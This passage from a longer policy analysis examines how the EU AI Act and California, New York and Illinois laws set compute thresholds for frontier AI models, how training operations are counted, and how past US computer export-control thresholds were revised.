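The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still shows that figure in the text as of 27 July 2026. Three American states use a figure of 10^26, measured in a different unit.

| Law | Threshold | Unit | Applies from |
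|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Floating-point operations | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations | January 2027 |

All four laws count later training as well as the first run. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's policy database (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats that list, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed law kept the 10^26 definition.

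New York began with a broader definition. The version signed in December 2025 also covered models whose developers had spent at least $5 million on distilling a frontier model into a smaller one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as close to California's law. The definition in the amending bill does not mention distillation (New York State Senate, 2026).

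The state laws define a frontier model by training computation alone. Under the European rules, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A model with those capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk category however its developer trained it. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria, such as the number of parameters and data quality, on which the Commission can designate further models.

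The Commission also uses a much lower figure, 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. It first proposed 10^22, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. In the examples behind the figure, a language model with 600 million parameters passes 10^23 while one with 3.8 billion falls short, because the smaller model's developer trained it on 11 times as much text.

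### Counting from the model

Developers can count operations from the design of the model, without knowing anything about the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule that the Bureau later decided not to enforce, derives the usual formula from a single layer of neurons. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1 million weights. To process one item of training data, the chip uses each weight in one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations, so the layer takes 2 million operations. The chip then works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight and each input contributed. That takes two more multiply-accumulates per weight, or 4 million operations. The total is six operations per weight for each item of data.

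For a language model, the European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in an annex to its guidelines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (weights and other learned values) and D the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 26 trillion training tokens takes about 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations with 37 billion parameters, a third of the European threshold, and 6.0 × 10^25 with all 671 billion, six times the threshold. The Commission limits the formula to dense models but defines P as the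 total number of parameters, so a developer who applied it to V3 by mistake would get the higher figure.

The formula also leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the same text, which grows as texts get longer. The Commission treats this work as negligible if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it can take in, a condition that practically every language model meets. The paper the Commission cites, by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), instead compares a twelfth of the number of tokens with the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. For a width of 8,192, the omitted work adds about 8% with texts of 8,192 tokens but 133% with texts of 131,072 tokens. Developers have usually done most of their training on shorter texts, so the error is normally small.

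### Counting from the hardware

The other method multiplies four figures:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation, the share of the peak that the chips reach on average. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, about the same as Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers, and utilisation is 40%:

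20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25

This is enough to train the dense model above. The run passes the European threshold on the 15th day but never reaches the American one.

Developers have records of their chips and hours, but they can easily misjudge utilisation. The European Commission gives the example of an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours to train on H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates that training took 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The description matches Llama 3.2 1B, for which Meta reports the same number of hours, 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives 6.6 × 10^22 operations, about a tenth as many. Either the chips ran at about 5% of their peak, or they spent much of their time on other work, such as running the larger models whose outputs Meta used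 in training.

The Commission lets developers choose either method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. It also excludes some of the work that chips do. To save memory, developers often have chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again. If the chips repeat the whole forward calculation, they do eight operations per parameter and token, but the Commission counts only six.

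### The same run with 8-bit arithmetic

If the developer switches to 8-bit arithmetic and the chips run twice as fast at the same utilisation, the total doubles:

20,000 × 7,776,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26

The run now passes 10^26 operations on the 73rd day, with the same chips. The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, and the state laws do not distinguish by precision either, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. The export measure for chips, total processing performance (TPP), weights operations by bit length, so this chip scores 16,000 at either 16 or 8 bits.

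The count rises only because the developer does more training. In 90 days, the faster chips could train the 400-billion-parameter model on 52 trillion tokens. If the developer stopped at 26 trillion, training would take 45 days and the count would still be 6.2 × 10^25. A faster chip lets a developer reach a threshold sooner and for less money, but it does not change the number of operations needed to train a given model.

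In practice, 8-bit training is less than twice as fast as 16-bit training. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, and the main run took 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800s. By the formula above, the chips reached about 35% of their 16-bit peak but 17% of their 8-bit peak. In the example, the 8-bit run reaches 10^26 operations only if utilisation stays above 32%.

Counting short and long operations equally makes sense if they train a model about equally well, and so far they seem to. In DeepSeek's tests, the training error with 8-bit arithmetic stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly with 4-bit arithmetic. It scored 62.58% on a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for a version trained with 8-bit arithmetic. If operations were weighted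 by bit length, the 4-bit model's training would have counted as about half as much compute as the 8-bit model's, despite the nearly equal test results.

### Training with whole numbers

The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. The word "assignment" suggests that storing a result also counts as an operation. A multiply-accumulate would then count as at least three operations, while the Commission's formula counts it as two.

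A developer might argue that integer arithmetic does not count. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. If the matrices contain 8-bit integers, each usually has a scale factor that relates the integers to the real values they represent. The chip does the 137 billion operations on integers, then rescales the 16.8 million results with one floating-point multiplication each, or one for every 8,192 integer operations. If only floating-point operations counted, the matrix multiplications in a run of 6.2 × 10^25 operations would count as only 7.6 × 10^21.

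The argument is weaker than it looks. The Act describes floating-point numbers as integers of fixed precision scaled by an exponent, and 8-bit integers that share a power-of-two scale factor also fit that description. The Commission's formula for dense models uses parameters and tokens, so it gives the same result for any number format. Even if a court accepted the argument, the developer would escape only the presumption, and the Commission could still classify the model based on its capabilities.

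Integer training is technically plausible. Chen and colleagues reported in *INT v.s. FP* (2025) that they had trained small language models using 8-bit integers with almost no loss of quality. But Nvidia cut the 8-bit integer speed of its B300 to a small fraction of the B200's, so a developer with B300s would have to accept much slower training to use this argument.

The state laws avoid the problem by counting "integer or floating-point" operations, but that wording may include too much. In the CUDA function for multiplying matrices shown earlier, each step of the loop does two floating-point operations on the data and, as written, about six integer operations to find the numbers in memory and keep track of the loop. If all eight counted, a training run measured at 2.5 × 10^25 operations by the usual method would reach 10^26. Better software does much less of this bookkeeping, so the count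 would depend on how the code was written. Developers do not normally count this way, and a court would probably follow their practice, but none of the three state laws specifies a method.

### Training with analog signals

Neither wording fits analog chips well. The in-memory grid of 256 × 256 cells described earlier does the work of 131,072 operations in each step, but the chip converts only 512 numbers between digital and analog form. A voltage is neither an integer nor a floating-point number, so on a strict reading of the laws, little would count beyond the conversions and the work of the surrounding digital circuits.

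Officials have written broader definitions. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly refers to "computational operations, such as integer or floating-point operations", and the words "such as" mean that the definition could also include analog operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security went further in its 2025 rule and counted the mathematical operations that training requires "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This definition is the clearest of these, but AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists the rule as defunct.

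| Text | Integer-only training | Analog training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably counts | Unclear, but the Commission can use other criteria |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Counts | Unclear |
| Separate Illinois bill | Counts | Probably counts |
| 2025 export rule | Counted | Counted |

The gap has little practical use so far. At 100 nanoseconds per step, the 90-day run above would need about 6 million grids running continuously. Training also requires tiny, exact changes to the weights, which are hard to make in analog cells. Lawmakers could close the gap by copying the Bureau's wording.

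### Computation as a first filter

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended that governments use compute thresholds to decide which models need a closer look, for example through notification and testing, but advised against using them to decide which safety measures a model needs. False alarms are acceptable when a threshold only triggers this closer look, because the developer of a harmless model only has to do some extra paperwork and testing. A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

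Hooker argued the same year that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Newer, smaller models often outperform older, larger ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Llama 3 8B, released seven months later, took about a fifth as many (7.2 × 10^23) and did better on several common tests. Hooker also noted that developers improve models after training, for example by giving them tools, and that governments had offered little justification for the thresholds they chose.

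Several later models support Hooker's argument. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, well above the European threshold. DeepSeek's V3 followed five months later and equalled or beat it on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report, with less than a tenth of the operations. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training, which matched OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. R1's total was far below 10^25, so the threshold did not cover one of the most capable models of its time. Later that year, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had taken less computation to train than the older and generally weaker GPT-4.5.

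The threshold also covers more and more ordinary models. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months.

Computation still matters at the frontier. DeepSeek said in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that it had trained the model with fewer operations than the leading American models, that the model knew less about the world as a result, and that it planned to use more. A large training run is therefore good evidence that a developer is trying to reach the frontier, but a small one is weak evidence that the model is harmless. European officials accept that the measure has limits. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls computation "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. *Beyond FLOPs*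 (2026) lists other possible criteria, including test scores, revenue, the number of users and the number of parameters. Several of these can be measured only once a model exists or people are using it, so Heim and Koessler's argument for computation as a first filter still has some force.

### More capability from fewer operations

Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate has continued, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in December 2023, when European lawmakers agreed on the threshold, would take about 4.4 × 10^23 in December 2026, or about 1/23 as many.

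This may exaggerate what small developers can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested the main improvements one by one in small models. Ho's estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but the tested improvements explained less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the move to transformers, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computation. The gains are therefore much smaller for developers well below the thresholds than for those near or above them.

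Large developers can also use each improvement themselves. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in 2023 that a more efficient method lets the biggest developers reach new capabilities first, while others later reach the old ones more cheaply. A threshold of 10^26 operations can therefore still capture the frontier models but miss a growing number that would have been at the frontier a few years earlier. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of danger. If a certain level of skill in biology is dangerous in itself, it remains dangerous when better models exist.

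### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one. DeepSeek compared this with large-scale reinforcement learning, using a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model solved 47.0% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead trained on 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's R1 model.

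Distillation can take very few operations. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 1,000 worked solutions written by a Google model. The Alibaba model's score on the same competition rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10^19 operations at 40% utilisation, compared with about 3.5 × 10^24 for Alibaba's original training.

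The training compute counted for a distilled model depends heavily on the legal text. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 operations and keeps its weights secret. The model, which uses 200 billion parameters for each token, then generates 1 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10^23 operations. The company trains a new model with 8 billion parameters on those tokens, which takes another 4.8 × 10^22 operations.

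| Text | What counts for the small model | Total |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Its own training | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| EU guidelines | Its own training and the writing of the data | 4.5 × 10^23 |
| 2025 export rule | Those two and the training of the large model | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The state laws do not mention compute used to generate training data, so the total under those laws could be higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) counts this compute if the data is not public, even for examples the developer discards, but expressly excludes compute used to train the parent model. The export rule would have counted the parent's training because more than 10% of the small model's training used unpublished data from a single model with unpublished weights. A developer can therefore stay below the thresholds now in force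 by training a small model on the output of a large one. The large model would still be covered, though the obligations might fall on a different developer.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training, and it can make a model much more capable with relatively little computation. DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1, or 5% of what V3 had taken. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the same mathematics competition, up from 39.2% for V3. For V3.2, in late 2025, DeepSeek used more than 10% as much computation on later stages of training as on the first stage. xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the first stage.

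The laws count this work, so it is less of a gap than distillation. If a model writes four answers and learns from one, as in the earlier example, the European Commission appears to include all four, since it counts discarded training data. It excludes the training of a separate model that grades them. Chip-hours are a poor guide to the number of operations at this stage, because chips often wait for memory while generating answers. A developer who assumed 40% utilisation would therefore report too many operations.

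Inference does not count toward a training-compute threshold unless it produces training data. DeepSeek disclosed that its models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in one day in February 2025. Of the input tokens, 342 billion needed little new calculation because DeepSeek had saved the results. At two operations per token for each of 37 billion parameters, the other 434 billion input and output tokens took about 3.2 × 10^22 operations. At that rate, about 100 days of answering users takes as many operations as training V3 did.

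More inference can also make a model more capable. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's score from 50.0% to 56.7% by making it continue when it tried to stop reasoning. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. These gains fit Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate that developers can replace much of a model's training with inference. However, using 172 times the computation on every question requires a great many chips. Export rules on chips and data centres can therefore limit this kind of use, which training-compute thresholds do not cover.

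### What would happen on unchanged hardware

Most of these pressures would exist even if chip makers had stopped designing new chips in 2022. Better algorithms, distillation and reinforcement learning all work on the H100. Muennighoff and colleagues used H100s, and DeepSeek used a slowed-down version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Longer reasoning also works on ordinary GPUs.

| Pressure on the threshold | On 2022 chips | What newer chips add |
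|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Continues | Faster experiments |
| Distillation | Continues | Little |
| Reinforcement learning | Continues | Cheaper writing of answers |
| More inference | Continues | Much cheaper and faster answers |
| Shorter number formats | 8-bit training already possible | Fast 4-bit arithmetic |

Cheaper or faster chips let more developers reach 10^25 operations, so the threshold covers more models. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so more of the models the threshold was meant to cover fall below it. Recital 111 gives both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to adjust the European figure, but the first is a reason to lower it and the second is, at most, a reason to raise it.

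Better algorithms probably have a much larger effect than better chips. Epoch AI has estimated that AI chips deliver about 30% more performance per dollar each year, or 2.2 times as much after three years. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, algorithms improve by a factor of 23 in the same time.

Chip design matters most for inference, where the important change is specialisation. Taalas's HC1, which has one model built in, answers a single user much faster than a GPU can. This speed makes long reasoning more practical, even for a model whose training compute may be far below every threshold. The chip widens the gap between training compute and capability because it is less programmable than a GPU, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the graphics-chip argument.

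## How thresholds are revised, and how fast

American officials have often raised a threshold within months but have usually taken years to replace the formula behind it. The argument's fourth premise, that regulators will not revise the thresholds in time, is therefore mostly wrong about the numbers, though more accurate about the formulas. It may also prove right about training-compute thresholds for AI models, because the laws that set them are new and the figures have hardly changed.

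Raising a threshold is the easiest revision because the measurement stays the same. To replace the formula, officials have to agree on what to measure and then set new limits. They can also change the kind of rule, for example by dropping a limit on speed and basing the rule on who the buyer is.

### Raising the number

From 1999 to 2002, officials repeatedly raised the maximum speed of microprocessors that exporters could sell without a licence to civil buyers in countries such as China and Russia. They measured speed in MTOPS, the unit of composite theoretical performance (CTP).

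| In force from | Microprocessor level (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Before 1999 | 500 |
| January 1999 | 1,200 |
| July 1999 | 1,900 |
| November 1999 | 3,500 |
| June 2000 | 4,500 |
| Before January 2002 | 6,500 |
| March 2002 | 12,000 |

The levels of 1,200, 1,900 and 3,500 each lasted less than seven months. When the Bureau of Export Administration introduced the 3,500 level, it had already scheduled its next review for two months later. After the last increase, which the Federal Register dates to 21 March 2002, the threshold was 24 times its 1998 level.

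Part of that rise was catching up. From January 1999 the level rose tenfold in a little over three years, slightly more than doubling each year. In the same period the clock speed of Intel's fastest PC processor rose about fivefold, from 450 million to 2.2 billion cycles per second. Chips also came to do more operations per cycle, which CTP counted and clock speed does not, so their performance measured in CTP probably rose more than fivefold, closer to the rise in the level.

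Officials kept the limit above the speed of mass-market chips, but only narrowly. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market microprocessor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The limit had been 4,500 since June, and manufacturers expected to sell a chip rated at 6,100 by the autumn. The Bureau of Export Administration had anticipated this, forecasting in June that the next level would be between 5,500 and 7,000.

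The control level for whole computers, which had been 6,500 MTOPS, changed less often because the Wassenaar states had to agree on it first. The United States then took up to 15 months to implement each agreement.

| New control level | Wassenaar agreement | US rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 MTOPS | December 2000 | March 2002 | 15 months |
| 190,000 MTOPS | December 2002 | December 2003 | 12 months |
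| 0.75 weighted teraflops | December 2005 | April 2006 | 4 months |

The first two increases appear in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2002 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2003). The delays did less harm than the table suggests, because a licence exception let exporters ship many computers above the control level. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised the exception's limit to 85,000 MTOPS for about 50 countries, including China and Russia. When the control level reached 28,000 MTOPS, exporters had already been able for more than a year to ship machines three times that fast without a licence.

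### The report to Congress

Congress deliberately slowed some of these increases. Under the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to one of those 50 countries. If any of the reviewing departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but first had to report to Congress on whether other countries sold computers of that speed, what military uses the computers had and how those uses would affect national security.

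The President then had to wait 180 days, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2000). Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report by Congress's research service (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003). If computers double in speed every year, they become about 41% faster in 180 days but only 12% faster in 60, so the shorter wait was a minor obstacle. President Bush sent Congress the report on the new computer formula on 3 February 2006, and the Bureau of Industry and Security put the formula into force 80 days later.

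The reports justifying higher limits contained little analysis. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had found 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO found that President Clinton's August 2000 report, which justified raising the limit to that level, discussed only 22 of them and did not assess how any of them would affect national security.

Officials based the new limit of 28,000 MTOPS on the market. Manufacturers expected to be selling eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS widely by early 2001, so officials set the limit above that rating and called it "realistic and enforceable". This method keeps a threshold up to date with products, but it does not show whether the products below it are safe to sell.

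Senator Fred Thompson made that complaint at a March 2001 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001). He said that the limit had risen from 2,000 to 85,000 MTOPS in a year and that the country was "flying blind". His starting figure applied to military buyers. The licence-free limit for civil buyers had been at least 7,000 MTOPS since 1996, so it rose by a factor of about 12 at most. Senator Robert Bennett replied that France, Japan, Germany and China made chips comparable to some that the United States had tried to control, so strict American limits would mainly cost American companies sales.

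### Critics of the measure

GAO argued in December 2000 that raising the threshold could not make the control effective. Engineers had already built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of 28,000, from ordinary computers that needed no licence. Government and industry experts also told GAO that CTP was "outdated and invalid", because it depended heavily on clock speed and ignored how quickly a machine could fetch data from memory.

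GAO asked the Commerce Department to convene a panel of experts to assess alternatives. The Commerce and Defense departments accepted most of the findings but rejected the panel, saying they were already studying the question. GAO asked for evidence of such a study and received none.

In 2001 a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommended abolishing export controls on computer hardware. According to Washington Technology's *Study* (2002), the commission reasoned that building weapons requires specialised military software but not powerful computers, so officials should protect the software. Thompson and Senator John Warner objected that ending the controls would give other countries "the means to catch up".

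President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls on computers, but the 1998 act required him to keep them. A bill to repeal those requirements passed the Senate by 85 votes to 14 that September but never became law. The act made the threshold easy for the President to raise but hard to abandon, even when he thought it meaningless.

CTP's defenders, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, argued that it gave companies and officials a common scale for every type of computer, that the limit could be raised as technology advanced, and that nobody had agreed on anything better. The last point was true at the time. GAO listed 12 alternatives, but most of them did not address clusters.

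### Replacing the formula

Officials replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP) more than five years after GAO's report. Even before that report, in December 1997, a Defense Department meeting of officials, engineers and academics had concluded that CTP still worked for single processors but could misstate a whole computer's performance by a factor of two. The group advised reviewing any export measure every two years. On that schedule, officials would have reviewed CTP four times before replacing it.

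Changing a formula also means finding and converting every figure that depends on it. To convert the old limit of 6 MTOPS in its anti-terrorism control on computers to the 2006 formula, the Bureau of Industry and Security chose a chip that matched the limit, Intel's 386 from 1985, and converted that chip's score to 0.00001 weighted teraflops. The Bureau also found that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a figure of 500 MTOPS in a rule on how officials process licence applications, while the main control level rose from 260 to 190,000 MTOPS.

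The strongest evidence for the fourth premise comes from the years after 2006. Officials kept raising the APP threshold to keep it above ordinary computers, but they could do this without noticing that APP was the wrong measure for AI. They did not introduce a measure that counted low-precision arithmetic until October 2022, ten years after AlexNet. Once they had decided to control AI chips, they replaced their first formula within a year. Most of the earlier delay therefore came from failing to see the need for a new measure rather than from writing one.

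### Replacing the kind of rule

In January 2003 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped raising the limit on microprocessors and moved most of them to entry 3A991, a less restrictive category that required a licence only for countries the United States accused of supporting terrorism. In *Revision of Export Controls for General Purpose Microprocessors* (2003), the Bureau explained that chips were improving so quickly that it had to keep adjusting the limits, and that it did not want to use its limited resources on mass-market goods.

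The same rule added a control on military use. A Chinese computer maker could now buy an American processor of any speed for its office PCs, but an exporter needed a licence if it knew, or had reason to know, that a chip of 6,500 MTOPS or more would go into a weapon or to the armed forces, police or intelligence services of a country such as China or Russia. Officials would normally refuse the licence. The Bureau could also tell an individual exporter that sales to a particular buyer required one.

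Under the old rule, a limit of 6,500 MTOPS would soon have blocked ordinary sales, because every new PC would have exceeded it. The new rule still contained a number, but faster chips only meant that the military control covered more products, so the figure could go unrevised for years without hurting civil trade. But in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of the Microprocessor Military End-Use and End-User Control* adapted the control to newer chips and extended it to related software and technology.

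### Who can change the present thresholds

The powers to revise today's thresholds differ widely in speed, and so does the use that officials have made of them.

| Threshold | How it can change | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| US chip limits | The Bureau of Industry and Security issues a rule or writes to a company | Often |
| EU figure of 10^25 operations | The Commission adopts a delegated act | No change as of July 2026 |
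| California's figure of 10^26 | The legislature amends SB 53, with yearly advice from a state agency | No change |
| Model limit in the US export rule of January 2025 | Officials intended it to rise with the best public models | Officials dropped the rule before enforcing it |

The Bureau of Industry and Security can act quickly because export rules count as a military and foreign-affairs function, which exempts them from the usual requirement to invite public comments first. It can act even faster by letter, as it did with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. But a company can sometimes modify an existing chip faster than the bureau can issue a rule or a letter. Nvidia announced one such chip, the A800, a month after the October 2022 rule, and officials took a year to restrict it. That is still less than the 15 months Google needed for its first TPU, so officials can keep up with new designs better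 than with small changes to old ones.

In the European Union, the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Even an uncontroversial change to the 10^25 figure would therefore take at least a few months. The Commission has so far adapted the system through its guidelines, which explain how to count operations but cannot change the figure.

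California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, with the first recommendation due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can make those changes. The duty to review is still useful, because nobody had a similar duty to check whether APP suited AI.

The American export rule of January 2025 came closest to setting a threshold that adjusts automatically. It would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. That limit would have risen as developers published the weights of stronger models, because officials did not want to control models weaker than the best published one. Officials dropped the rule, so this mechanism was never tested.

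### Alternatives to a single fixed number

The four tests for a meaningful threshold also apply to the alternatives.

| Alternative | Easy to calculate | Tracks capability | Spares ordinary goods and firms | Hard to lower on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several parameters | Fairly | Better than one number | Depends on how they combine | Depends on how they combine |
| Limit relative to the frontier | Only if developers publish figures | Tracks rank, not danger | Yes | Yes |
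| Developer's revenue or spending | Yes | Weakly | Yes | Fairly |
| Capability tests | No | Best | Yes | No |
| End-use controls | No calculation needed | Tracks use | Yes | No |

A rule with several parameters can cover a chip that is slow by one measure and fast by another. A limit on memory bandwidth, for example, would have covered the H20. In 2000 Defense Department officials were considering a similar limit to single out vector supercomputers, of which manufacturers sold only about 300 a year. If a rule covers only chips that exceed every limit, as in 2022, a manufacturer can avoid it by reducing one figure. If exceeding any limit is enough, the rule is harder to avoid but covers more ordinary products. Each added parameter is also another number that can become outdated.

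**Relative limits.** A limit that rises automatically with the most powerful systems needs no revision. Some of the experts GAO consulted suggested requiring licences only for machines fast enough to join the Top500 list of supercomputers, which uses a public test. For AI models, the limit could be a tenth of the operations in the largest known training run. If the largest run took 10^26 operations and grew fourfold each year, the limit would rise from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 in three years. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would then fall below the limit without becoming any safer. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret.

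Sandia National Laboratories proposed tying the export limit to sales. A manufacturer could export a computer more freely after selling perhaps 100 or 500 units domestically to show that it was an ordinary commercial product. An American official objected that such a limit would have no basis in national security. The January 2026 chip rule combines a similar condition on American sales with performance limits.

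If rules apply to developers above a certain revenue or level of spending, a company cannot escape them by training a model more efficiently. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a figure that accountants already calculate. Such a rule could cover distillation and heavy use of inference, which training-compute thresholds miss. Its main drawback is that it would not cover small companies with capable models. The main training run of DeepSeek's V3 cost about $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding research and staff. A limit on total spending would cover a well-funded start-up that has no revenue yet, but regulators would have to decide which expenses count.

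Capability tests, which measure what a model can do, come closest to measuring the danger itself, and could have brought DeepSeek's R1 under a rule despite its low training compute. Apart from their cost and delay, their main weakness is that the results depend on how hard the testers try and on whether the developer has trained the model to do well or badly on them. In 2000, when officials considered rating computers with Linpack, a standard speed test, some computer makers raised the same problem, telling GAO that designers could get around any benchmark once officials had chosen it. A Commerce advisory committee also noted that changing a computer's operating system would change its score.

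A control on end use does not restrict civil trade or become outdated as chips get faster. Its weakness is that somebody has to find out how the buyer uses the product. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute in 1997, and how Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, some of which were no longer fast enough to need control.

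Officials have disagreed about whether to distinguish civil from military buyers. In October 2000 they dropped the distinction for computers because buyers could easily upgrade a permitted machine, but in January 2003 they introduced one for microprocessors. The distinction is harder to apply to AI, because a data centre can switch the same chips to a different use overnight. Remote monitoring might help, although laboratory and government experts told GAO in 2000 that it would not show which application a computer was running.
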